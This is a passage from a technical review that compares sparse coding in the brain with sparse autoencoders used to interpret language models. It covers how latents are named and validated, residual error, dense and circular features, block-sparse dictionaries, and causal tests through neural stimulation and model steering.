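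The Jennifer Aniston neuron raises the same question. It didn't respond to pictures of her with the actor Brad Pitt, so it had imperfect recall as a detector of her presence. It still received a perfect score because the researchers' statistical test counted those pictures as ones that should not activate it.

Language models now do much of the naming. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the usual method to SAEs for image-processing networks:

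1. A language model reads captions for parts of five images that strongly activate a latent, along with the activation values, and proposes an explanation.
2. A language model uses that explanation to predict the latent's activity on five other strongly activating images and five random ones.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

This is a better test than reading examples, because the explanation has to predict activity on new images. But images that strongly activate the latent and random images don't adequately test recall or the meaning of weak activations. Few of the random images will show the named thing, so the test can easily miss cases where the latent should be active but isn't.

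Balanced tests can also exaggerate precision. Suppose a latent is active on 90% of tokens about chess and 1% of other tokens. If half of the test tokens are about chess, its precision is 99%. In ordinary text, where one token in a thousand is about chess, its precision is about 8%.

Chiaburu and colleagues checked their naming score in a user study, then compared it with standard measures such as reconstruction quality, sparsity and overlap between dictionary elements. These measures did not correlate with the naming score or with one another. The results show that a sparse, accurate dictionary need not have latents that are easy to explain, but they come from vision SAEs and don't establish how closely the measures agree for language models. In language models, SAEs with largely random dictionaries can get fairly high naming scores.

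Unlike a physiologist with half an hour per patient, a researcher studying a language model can measure a latent's precision and recall at every level of activation, using passages chosen because they contain the named thing and others that contain only something similar. But even perfect measurements wouldn't show how much the weak activations matter to the model, because that depends on what later stages do with them, as it does for the weaker responses of neurons.

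### Predicting language cortex from SAE latents

Named latents can also be used to describe brain activity. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) uses SAE latents to predict how people's brains respond to sentences. Eight people listened to 200 sentences in a high-resolution fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small volumes of tissue called voxels. The researchers passed the same sentences through Gemma-2-2B and averaged each latent's activity over the tokens in each sentence.

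For each voxel, one regression selected a small set of latents, and a second used them to predict the voxel's response to held-out sentences. The researchers also included surprisal, a measure of how improbable the words were under a language model. A Matryoshka SAE with about 32,000 latents predicted responses about as well as the model's original activation vectors, using an average of 18 latents per voxel in the first set of tests. A JumpReLU SAE did somewhat worse.

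Some of the selected latents matched earlier descriptions of the voxels. In a group of 160 voxels that respond more to abstract sentences, the regressions selected a latent for scenery in 156 and one for emotions in 144. The scenery latent predicted weaker responses and the emotion latent stronger ones. For voxels that respond more to difficult sentences, adding latents to surprisal didn't significantly improve the predictions.

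The latents most useful for predicting brain responses tended to be general ones. The first 128 latents of the Matryoshka SAE, about 0.4% of the total, contributed most to predicting responses in the main language areas of cortex. This doesn't show that neurons in those areas represent only general features, because a voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and averaging over them could hide many that respond to specific features. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

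The predictions don't show that cortex uses a sparse code either, since the original dense vectors worked equally well. The latents' advantage is that researchers can try to name them, and here they based the names on their own reading of strongly activating examples. The regressions used weaker activations too, so a latent called "scenery" may have predicted brain responses partly through sentences that had little to do with scenery.

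Two commonly selected latents show how a name can mislead. Both were active on the first token of a text, so their average over a sentence fell as the number of tokens rose. All the sentences had the same number of words, but the tokeniser splits rare words into more pieces, so the averages indirectly measured how many rare words a sentence contained.

Lepori and colleagues also used latents to find a new group of voxels. Among those that responded reliably to sentences but didn't fit the earlier descriptions, 32 shared a set of latents related to people. They then searched for the same profile in 1,490 other voxels, without using the voxels' locations. In the five participants with enough matching voxels to analyse, 80% of the matches were in a region near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes that helps people reason about others' thoughts. The figure was 23% for voxels that the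 same latents predicted well but that had a different profile.

This supports the "people" label better than readable examples alone, because the search could have found matching voxels anywhere in the left hemisphere. However, the profile was unclear in the other three participants, and the researchers located the region from a map based on other people rather than testing these participants directly.

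## Codes that are dense, mixed or continuous

Sparse patterns suit a memory for many separate events because they overlap so little. But an animal often needs to apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, and some overlap helps it do so. In *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, Spanne and Jörntell (2015) made this their main argument against sparseness as a general principle. In their view, neuroscientists had almost come to agree that sparse coding has only advantages, and had neglected its drawbacks, especially poorer generalisation. They also doubted that sparseness is useful to measure and that experiments support sparse coding well.

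Spanne and Jörntell argued that other mechanisms, including silent synapses and inhibitory interneurons, can provide the fast learning and large memory capacity that theorists had credited to sparse coding alone. A silent synapse is a connection that is physically present but transmits no signal. If most of an output neuron's synapses are silent, the neuron receives signals from only a few inputs, so learning one response need not disturb many others, even when the inputs are densely active.

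### Telling inputs apart and generalising

A small task shows the conflict. Suppose an animal sees red or blue circles and squares. One unit represents colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue) and another represents shape (+1 for circle, −1 for square). The animal learns from circles alone that red means food and blue means no food. A simple learner can subtract the response to a blue circle from the response to a red circle and use the result, (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0), as its output weights. Its output is 2 for both a red circle and a red square, so it generalises perfectly to the new shape.

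These two units can't support an exclusive-or rule, in which only red circles and blue squares come with food. As with the fly's two odour channels, that takes a third unit, which here responds to the product of colour and shape. Strengthening this unit has the following effect:

| Strength of the product unit | Output for a red circle (trained) | Output for a red square (new) | Gap in the product unit's response between food and no food under exclusive-or |
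|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

At full strength, the third unit makes exclusive-or easiest to learn but removes all generalisation from circles to squares, because the four patterns are equally far apart. A sparse code with one unit for each combination also makes the patterns equally far apart and generalises no better. The three-unit code is dense, with each unit positive in half of the cases, so dense activity doesn't guarantee generalisation. The patterns have to overlap along a variable that matters in the new situation, such as colour here.

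Omri Barak, Mattia Rigotti and Stefano Fusi (2013) analysed this trade-off for units that mix their inputs through random connections. The balance depended on the share of inputs to which each unit responds. The best share varied with the task but was close to 10% in all the realistic cases they examined, which is evidence against extreme sparseness but not against sparseness in general. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, a review of the fly's olfactory system, reaches a similar conclusion. If each odour activated only one Kenyon cell, a fly could represent at most about 2,000 odours, and it would miss an odour whenever that cell failed to respond.

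Xie and colleagues found, in a model of the cerebellum (*Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*), that the best share of active units can be much higher when similar inputs need similar outputs. It stayed below 10%, whatever the number of patterns or the amount of noise, only when the task was to sort random patterns into categories. Spanne and Jörntell's objection is therefore strongest for tasks such as smooth control of movement and weakest for memorising arbitrary associations.

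### Mixed selectivity in prefrontal cortex

A unit that responds to the product of colour and shape has nonlinear mixed selectivity, because its response to a combination isn't the sum of its responses to the parts. In 2013 Rigotti and colleagues reported that such neurons are important in prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and following rules. They analysed 237 neurons from monkeys that had to remember two objects in order, with 24 combinations of objects and task. The responses varied along about as many dimensions as 24 combinations allow, and along fewer when the monkeys made mistakes. This suggests that the mixing helps the monkeys perform the task, although the evidence is correlational.

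Other recordings show less mixing. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity*, a 2022 comparison of prefrontal and parietal cortex, reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas, with somewhat more in prefrontal cortex. Some of the disagreement may arise because laboratories trained their animals for different lengths of time. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compares a model whose neurons mix colour and shape at random with a minimal one whose neurons respond only to what the task requires. The random model discriminates better but generalises less well. As monkeys learned an exclusive-or rule, their prefrontal activity moved from the random pattern towards the minimal one.

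Mixed selectivity is also compatible with sparse activity. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes mice given another exclusive-or problem, in which they had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to choose between left and right. Some neurons in the back of the cortex were selective for just one type of trial. These neurons mixed memory with vision, and a relatively small number of them could represent the direction of the reward accurately.

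### The spectrum of activity in V1

In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Carsen Stringer and colleagues asked how many independent patterns of activity V1 uses. They recorded about 10,000 neurons in awake mice viewing 2,800 natural images. The variance along the nth principal component of the responses was proportional to 1/n.

With 1,000 components and an exact 1/n spectrum, the first 10 components account for 39% of the variance, the next 90 for 30% and the last 900 for 31%. A few shared patterns therefore carry much of the variance, but the many weak ones together carry too much to ignore. Maximally efficient coding would make all the components equally strong. Stringer and colleagues proved that if the variance fell off any more slowly than it does, the code couldn't be smooth, and tiny changes in an image could dominate the population's response.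 They interpreted the spectrum as a compromise between efficiency and robustness to such changes. The power-law spectrum of natural images didn't cause the neural one, which persisted when they removed that property from the images.

Later work supports high dimensionality but disputes the exact law:

- *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar exponent in macaques, from only 166 neurons.
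- *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* applied a method that can detect curved surfaces to the mouse data. It estimated about 150 dimensions and found no hidden low-dimensional surface.
- *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) corrected for noise and found that the later components fall off faster than 1/n. V1's responses are then substantially lower-dimensional than Stringer and colleagues thought. Models of V1 also predicted the strongest components more than 25% better than they predicted single neurons.

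Beyeler and colleagues mention studies suggesting that V1 responses are neither sparse nor low-dimensional. Sparsity and dimensionality are separate properties, because rotating a population's responses can make a sparse code dense without changing the variance along any principal component. The spectrum of these variances therefore can't be used to tell whether V1 responses are sparse. It does cast doubt on treating V1 as a set of independent coefficients, because independent coefficients of equal variance would have a flat spectrum.

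### Neurons with a raised baseline

Neurons that are seldom silent provide more direct evidence against a purely sparse code. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, published in November 2026, reports recordings from macaque V1 and from V4, a later visual area. The researchers trained a neural network to predict each neuron's responses and used the 443 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4 that it predicted well. These "digital twins" let them estimate each neuron's response to 1.2 million images, far more than a monkey could view.

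They classified neurons by skewness, which is high when a few images cause much stronger responses than the rest. They called a neuron non-sparse if its skewness was below 2, the value for an exponential distribution. 315 of the V1 neurons (71%) and 168 of the V4 neurons (82%) were non-sparse. These neurons tended to have higher firing rates than sparse neurons while the monkey looked at a grey screen, and natural images both raised and lowered their rates from that baseline.

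The images that suppressed a neuron had as much in common with each other as those that excited it. In V1, the suppressing images might share an orientation, a stripe width or a texture that differed from the preferred one. In V4, the exciting and suppressing features were more complex, such as two different arrangements of contours or colours. A feature that excited one neuron often suppressed another.

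The researchers also plotted images by their similarity to each V4 neuron's most exciting and most suppressing images. A linear function of these two similarities explained an average of 23% of the variance in a non-sparse neuron's predicted responses, compared with 4% when random images replaced the two extremes. The two features therefore contribute to the response but leave much of it unexplained.

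A non-negative sparse code describes such a neuron poorly. Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes per second for a grey screen, 25 for a vertical edge and 2 for a fine texture. If its coefficient is the firing rate, the coefficient is almost never zero, and the sparsity penalty applies to the baseline on every image. If the coefficient is the difference from baseline, it is 15 for the edge but −8 for the texture, which a non-negative code doesn't allow.

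Allowing negative coefficients, as Olshausen and Field did in 1996, solves only part of the problem. A negative coefficient subtracts the same pattern that a positive one adds, so the image that suppresses a neuron most should be its preferred image with light and dark reversed. Simulated simple cells behaved much like this, but many real neurons had suppressing features that differed from their preferred features in other ways. Two non-negative coefficients could represent the two features, but then the neuron's firing rate would be the difference between them, and an electrode would no longer record either coefficient directly.

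Sparse coding might explain some of the suppression as competition between units. In the LCA, overlapping units inhibit each other. This inhibition has no visible effect on a unit that is already silent, but it would reduce the firing of a neuron with a raised baseline.

The proportions are also less certain than the existence of such neurons. Electrodes tend to miss quiet cells, so 71% probably overstates the share of non-sparse neurons in V1. Most of the analysis uses predicted responses, and the models predicted only 52% of the V4 neurons well enough to include. However, the recordings confirm the suppression. A non-sparse neuron typically responded below baseline to the test image that the model predicted would suppress it most.

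### Components that come in groups

Even where the coefficients of an image are sparse, they aren't independent, and complex cells in V1 seem to take advantage of this. A complex cell responds to stripes of a particular orientation regardless of their phase, meaning where the light and dark bars fall. The standard model uses two Gabor filters, g₁ and g₂, whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

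r = (g₁ · x)² + (g₂ · x)²

For stripes of strength A and phase φ, the two dot products are A cos φ and A sin φ. Their squares add up to A², so the cell's response doesn't depend on the phase. As the stripes drift, the pair of dot products moves around a circle of radius A, and the cell responds to that radius.

A cos φ and A sin φ are uncorrelated over many images with random phases. But they aren't independent, because both are zero when the stripes are absent and at least one is large when the stripes are strong. In learned dictionaries for natural images, elements with similar positions and orientations have the same kind of dependence. A penalty that treats each coefficient separately can't represent it.

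In 2000 Aapo Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer proposed independent subspace analysis to handle these groups. It assumes that the groups are independent of one another but allows coefficients within a group to be dependent. In a simple version, the penalty for a group of two is √(a₁² + a₂²). The coefficients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have a penalty of about 1, whereas a sum of absolute values would give 1 for the first pair and about 1.41 for the second. A change of phase no longer affects the penalty, but activating a second group still does. Trained on natural images, the method learned groups of filters with similar orientations and positions but different phases, and the length of each group's response vector behaved much like the response of a complex cell.

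Yubei Chen, Dylan Paiton and Bruno Olshausen introduced the sparse manifold transform in 2018. Its second stage learns how the elements of a sparse dictionary relate to one another. It treats the elements as landmarks on a continuous surface and uses video to place them, assuming that the scene changes smoothly from frame to frame. Suppose elements 2 and 3 represent an edge at positions 2 and 3, and the second stage has given them the coordinates 2 and 3. An edge halfway between those positions might activate both elements at 0.5. The second stage then computes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, the edge's actual position. The method aims to recover this position, using the sparse coefficients as an intermediate step.

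### The part that sparse autoencoders leave out

Most SAEs for language models use an ungrouped penalty or limit on activity, and they always leave a residual. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that a power law plus a constant best described how the error falls as the number of latents grows. The constant is the error that would remain with an infinitely large dictionary. In the curve given earlier for Gemma 2 9B, the constant is 18.6% of the variance, and going from one million latents to 16 million would reduce the unexplained share only from 22% to 20%. Gao and colleagues suggested that the constant might come from parts of the activations with a denser structure, such as Gaussian noise.

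Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well a linear function of the activation could predict the residual. If an activation is (s, t) and an SAE reproduces only s, the residual is (0, t), which a linear map predicts perfectly. If a latent sometimes switches off when it should be weakly active, the resulting error is harder to predict with a linear map.

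Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, linear maps predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the residual vector and 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. Tokens that were difficult for small SAEs also tended to be difficult for large ones. Engels and colleagues concluded that SAEs miss large linear subspaces of the activations.

They then separated the predictable part of the residual (linear error) from the rest (nonlinear error). In middle layers, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, as long as the average number of active latents didn't change. Only the linear error shrank, so it probably contains the features that larger dictionaries learn. New SAEs fitted the nonlinear error less well than the linear error, and their latents were less interpretable. Replacing the one-pass encoder with a search at inference time reduced the nonlinear error only slightly,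 so a weak encoder isn't its main cause.

The floor may not be a property of the language model. Engels and colleagues estimated it for SAEs with about 60 active latents per token, well below the 200 or so that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggested for two smaller models. If 200 features are active, an SAE limited to 60 active latents will leave something out, however large its dictionary. The estimate also extrapolates to SAEs larger than any that have been trained.

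#### Why dense components are easy to lose

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, proved that a sparsity penalty can suppress a dense component even if the dictionary is perfect. They modelled the activation for a passage of reasoning as

h = av₁ + bg

where v₁ is the direction of a cue that often accompanies reasoning, such as the word "wait". The vector g is random and represents everything that differs between one passage and another. It is spread evenly over many other directions, with an average squared length of 1.

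When the dictionary consists of these perpendicular directions, the penalty λ on the sum of absolute values reduces the size of every coefficient by λ/2 and sets to zero any that were smaller than that. Take a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its squared length. The share that survives of the varying component depends on how widely it is spread:

| Number of directions | Share of squared length that survives |
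|---|---|
| 1 | 72% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 100 | 1% |

With 100 directions, most coefficients are below the threshold, although together they are as strong as the cue. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK. The model is deliberately simple and doesn't describe how an SAE learns its dictionary.

Their experiments are consistent with it. They selected latents that were much more active on reasoning than on other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Depending on the combination, 45–90% of these latents became active when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into non-reasoning text. For the remaining latents they examined, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. None of the latents met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The language models may still represent reasoning, but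 in a form too widely distributed for one latent to capture.

### Latents that are active on many tokens

Some SAE latents are dense, despite the pressure towards sparsity. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues tested whether these latents are artefacts that a better training method should remove. They removed the dense latents' subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents, which suggests that the original ones came from the activations and not from the training method.

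Many dense latents form pairs with nearly opposite dictionary elements. A non-negative code needs such a pair to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is usually nonzero, one of the two latents is active on almost every token. A visual neuron with a raised baseline, by contrast, can signal in both directions by itself. The need for pairs may also help explain why allowing negative coefficients made SAEs more stable in the experiments of Nelson and colleagues.

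Sun and colleagues linked some dense latents to the position of a token in the text, to parts of speech and to how uncertain the model is about the next token. Nearly every token has such properties, so there is no reason to expect the model to represent them sparsely. Other dense latents mainly reconstructed a leading principal component and had no clear meaning. A language model's activations therefore probably combine sparse components with some that are always present, and the average number of active latents can be low even when both kinds exist.

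### Circles and curves

The days of the week repeat in a fixed order. In 2024 Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud and colleagues looked for groups of related SAE elements and found that the activations for days, and for months, formed circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They argued that such a circle is a single two-dimensional feature if no choice of axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together.

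An ordinary SAE can represent a circle in two ways. Four latents along the positive and negative directions of two axes reproduce every point exactly, with up to two active at once. But none of them corresponds to a day. Alternatively, latents can be spaced evenly around the circle, with only the nearest one active:

| Latents around the circle | Largest share of squared length lost |
|---|---|
| 8 | 15% |
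| 16 | 4% |
| 32 | 1% |

A strict limit on the number of active latents favours this tiling, and the tiling keeps improving as the dictionary grows. Each latent may have an accurate name, such as "hues close to green", but no latent represents hue itself. Halving the distance between neighbouring latents takes about twice as many latents on a curve and about a thousand times as many on a ten-dimensional surface.

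Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied a curve of this kind in 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku can continue text that has a fixed line width, so it must track how many characters are already on the line. They found a family of latents, each active over a range of counts. The ranges overlapped and grew wider at higher counts. The average activations for different counts lay along a single curve that twisted through about six dimensions. The latents tiled the curve, but the curve's shape was a simpler description of what the model represented. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) studies the same problem in curved features more generally, where many latents may tile one feature.

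Neuroscientists are familiar with tiling. Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues showed in 1986 that each neuron in a monkey's motor cortex fires most for one direction of reaching and less for directions further from it. Adding up the neurons' preferred directions, weighted by their activity, gives the direction of the movement. The population represents direction, and a list of each neuron's preferred direction would miss the relation between them. An analyst who lists SAE latents one by one can miss the same kind of relation.

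### Circles from one-dimensional features

A circular arrangement doesn't prove that a feature is two-dimensional. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network can arrange the months in a circle by compressing separate one-dimensional features that occur together in a regular way.

The four seasons illustrate this. Suppose that each season is a separate feature with a variance of 1, that neighbouring seasons have a covariance of 0.3 because texts often mention them together, and that opposite seasons are uncorrelated. The principal components are then:

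| Pattern across spring, summer, autumn and winter | Variance |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.6 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1.0 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1.0 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.4 |

A linear network with only three dimensions does best by dropping the last pattern, which loses 0.4 of the total variance of 4. Giving three seasons their own axes and estimating the fourth from them would lose 0.78. In the two middle patterns, the seasons lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), evenly spaced around a circle, even though the data contain no circular feature and a text can mention several seasons at once.

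Neighbouring seasons overlap positively in this arrangement, so interference between them tends to push their reconstructions in the right direction. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* calls the general case linear superposition, because a decoder without a ReLU can reconstruct the features. Words related to a month made that month easier to reconstruct, whereas in the usual account of superposition other active features only cause errors.

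The two explanations differ because a position on a circle has one value at a time, while separate features can be active together at any strengths. Values between the named days also help distinguish them, since seven latents can describe the seven weekdays exactly whether or not the model has a continuous path between Monday and Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) revisits weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL, using steering, natural text and a comparison with times of day, and argues for a set of spokes instead of a ring. If so, an ordinary dictionary may suit weekdays better than it suits a quantity such as a character count, which the model has to update step by step.

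### Dictionaries made of blocks

SAEs differ in the shapes of feature they can capture. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) adapts the term "receptive field" to mean the set of activations for which a latent is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, this set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If three concepts lie at 1, 2 and 3 along the same direction, no such latent can be active for the middle one alone. A TopK SAE can separate concepts by angle, but it activates a fixed number of latents, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE, SpaDE, to avoid both restrictions, and it found concepts the others missed.

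Other researchers have returned to the grouping that Hyvärinen and Hoyer used for images. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes a method that Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2026. It models an activation as

x = Σ z_g D_g + e

where the sum covers only the few active blocks. Each D_g is a set of perpendicular directions, and z_g is a short list of numbers that gives a position within that block. In the version the paper studies, the encoder projects the activation onto every block, keeps the k blocks with the longest projections and sets the others to zero. Within an active block, there is no penalty on using every direction. A block of two directions can therefore represent a colour circle as one component, and it stays active as the hue changes.

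The analyst also has to choose the block's size. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes this choice less rigid with a penalty that shrinks unneeded dimensions within each block. It also proves that, under its assumptions, a single sufficiently wide block can hold a multi-dimensional feature, and that the best solution recovers the feature's subspace.

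Recovering a subspace doesn't determine the axes within it. Rotating a block's directions and its coordinates together leaves the reconstruction and the length of the projection unchanged, so the individual directions have no meaning. That is appropriate for a circle, but not if the block has combined two separate features that often occur together. A block also fits the seasons in the example above, although each season is a separate feature, so a good fit doesn't show which of the two explanations of circles is correct. A block doesn't describe the shape of what it contains, either. A six-dimensional block could hold the curve for character counts, but it could also represent any other point in that space, so the analyst would still have to find the curve.

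## Whether the system uses its sparse components

Much of the evidence so far comes from decoders, which researchers have used, for example, to identify images from V1 activity and to predict labels from SAE latents. A decoder can show that activity contains information, but not that the rest of the system uses it. Testing whether the system uses it requires changing the activity and observing the effect.

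### Prediction and intervention

Suppose a network's output is y = 2s, where s is the activity of one unit, and the activity of a second unit, t, is always half of s. A decoder given only t can predict y perfectly by multiplying t by 4. But setting t to another value leaves y unchanged, because the network doesn't use t to compute y.

Interventions can also be misleading. Suppose the output is instead 2s + ReLU(t − 5), and t never exceeds 2 for ordinary inputs. Setting t to 8 raises the output by 3, even though t has no effect on the output in normal operation. Similarly, a brain may respond to an artificial pattern of activity that it never otherwise produces or uses.

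How well an SAE latent predicts a model's answer can differ greatly from how much it affects that answer. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares regression coefficients, which measure how well a latent predicts the probability of a model's answer, with the effect of steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. Among the latents with the largest coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the steering effect. Depending on the setting, 21% to 50% of the coefficients had the opposite sign to the steering effect.

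### Stimulating one neuron

*The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state* points out that neuroscientists have mostly relied on correlations to study how cortex influences behaviour, because manipulating chosen cells is difficult. In *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, Houweling and Brecht (2008) stimulated single neurons in rats. They first trained the rats to lick when electrical pulses stimulated the area of cortex that receives input from the whiskers. Once the rats could detect weak currents, the researchers mixed in trials in which they made just one neuron fire.

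On average, stimulating a neuron induced a response in 5% of trials. Excitatory neurons had weak effects, while inhibitory neurons had stronger and more variable ones. An effect this small is hard to detect in a single cell. If a rat licks in 15% of trials without stimulation and 20% with it, an experimenter needs about 900 trials of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The evidence therefore comes mainly from combining data from many cells.

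Stimulating a neuron doesn't always have such an effect. Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008) stimulated single cells in the part of the thalamus that relays whisker signals, and the animals responded no more often than in trials without stimulation. This was surprising because this area has relatively few neurons, so each might be expected to matter more. At the other extreme, *What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour* reports that each spike of a cell in the facial nucleus, which controls the whisker muscles, causes a small movement after a fixed delay.

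These experiments show that a few extra spikes in cortex can influence behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the brain normally reads single neurons, because the rats had learned to report artificial stimulation. *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance* (Borst and Houweling, 2018) came closer to testing normal use. It found that an excitatory neuron's influence on detection was related to how strongly the neuron responded to whisker movement, and that strong activity in one highly sensitive neuron could improve detection.

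However, they also concluded that the brain gives extra weight to inhibitory neurons and to deep-layer neurons with strong sensory responses. Deep-layer neurons generally fire more than those in the upper layers, where the evidence for sparse activity is strongest. So the cells that most influence detection may not be the most sparsely active.

### Activating groups of neurons in V1

In 2019 two teams activated chosen neurons in mouse V1 by aiming patterns of light at cells they had made light-sensitive. Luis Carrillo-Reid, Rafael Yuste and colleagues trained mice to lick for one orientation of moving stripes and not for another, and identified the neurons that were active together during the task. Stimulating as few as two neurons from the relevant group could reactivate the whole group and improve the mice's performance, while stimulating unselective neurons made it worse. Sometimes the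 mice licked in response to stimulation even without stripes.

James Marshel, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues also trained mice to distinguish two orientations. Activating neurons that preferred one orientation made the mice behave as if they had seen it. Once the number of stimulated neurons passed a critical level, activity spread to many others with similar preferences. Smaller groups in layer 5, a deep layer, worked as well as larger groups in the upper layers.

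These results are better evidence that the brain uses its sparse components than an animal's ability to detect a single active neuron, because the animals' choices matched the neurons' preferences. But the stimulation also activated other neurons, so the results don't show that later areas rely on only two neurons, or even a few dozen. They support the view that later areas use groups of similarly tuned cells, but don't establish how small a group is enough.

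The route from V1 to behaviour is also somewhat uncertain. *Coexistence of state, choice, and sensory integration coding in barrel cortex LII/III* warns that activating a group of cells may produce a perception through pathways the animal doesn't normally use. Switching cells off can distract the animal or disturb distant areas. In the whisker system, animals can still perform some touch-guided tasks after losing the whole primary somatosensory cortex. The same study therefore targeted the cortical column for a particular whisker and shifted the animals' reports in both directions, which is harder to explain as a general disturbance.

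### Reactivating a memory

In the hippocampus, experimenters can take a different approach and tag the cells that an animal activates during an experience. Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues did this in 2012 with mice whose recently active cells in the dentate gyrus produced a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the mice's food prevented the tagging until the researchers removed the drug.

1. With the drug withdrawn, the mice received foot shocks in one chamber, and the researchers tagged a minority of dentate cells that were active there.
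2. With the drug restored, the mice went into a different chamber that they had no reason to fear.
3. When the researchers shone light on the tagged cells, the mice froze, as they do when they are afraid.

Mice with a similar share of tagged cells but no shocks did not freeze under the light. Mice that had been shocked in one chamber but whose cells had been tagged in another, harmless one did not freeze either. Neither light in the hippocampus nor reactivating the memory of just any place was therefore enough to cause fear.

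This is strong evidence that a sparse group of cells can retrieve something specific the animal has learned. The pattern was less artificial than one chosen by an experimenter, although the light made the cells fire together instead of reproducing their original timing. But freezing is a single, coarse response, so it doesn't show how much of the experience the mice recalled or that each tagged cell represents a separate component of the memory. The fly experiment tests ordinary use more directly, because removing inhibition changes the responses to real odours and impairs the fly's ability to tell them apart.

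### Steering language models

Stimulating an ensemble resembles steering a language model with an SAE latent. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods at steering and at detecting concepts in text. It used 500 concepts, taken from descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, for each of two layers in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Another language model helped generate 144 labelled training examples per concept for the methods that needed them.

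The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

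| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
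| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering, so a direction that works for detecting a concept may not work well for producing it. Choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Even a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the language model's activations, scored 0.914 for detection.

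SAEs did poorly compared with prompting but had a higher steering score than the linear probe. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' weakness to the descriptions of the latents, which often name particular words and miss more abstract concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure, and SAEs then came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark. This suggests that the original test underestimated SAEs. But the better results required labelled data, and LoRA had scored well below prompting.

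The random seed used to train an SAE also matters. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 SAE dictionaries by steering an astronomical image model. All of them beat random directions of the same length, but the share of lost performance that steering recovered varied by up to 18.4 percentage points when only the seed changed. AxBench used one published SAE per layer, so it can't show how much its SAE scores would vary between training runs.

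### Probing under difficult conditions

SAE latents might still help a classifier that has little or unreliable training data, because it could select from ready-made concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained a classifier on the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five ordinary methods trained on the raw activations.

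Comparing the best of many SAE classifiers with a single baseline would favour SAEs by chance. The researchers instead chose a method as a practitioner would, by picking the one that did best on validation data, and then measured its accuracy on separate test data. They checked whether adding SAEs to the available methods improved that accuracy.

Using sparse autoencoder (SAE) classifiers didn't improve average performance with plentiful data, with as few as two training examples, or with classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%. The test on mislabelled data compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression, because the validation labels were also unreliable, and the SAE again had no advantage. SAE classifiers often generalised worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language.

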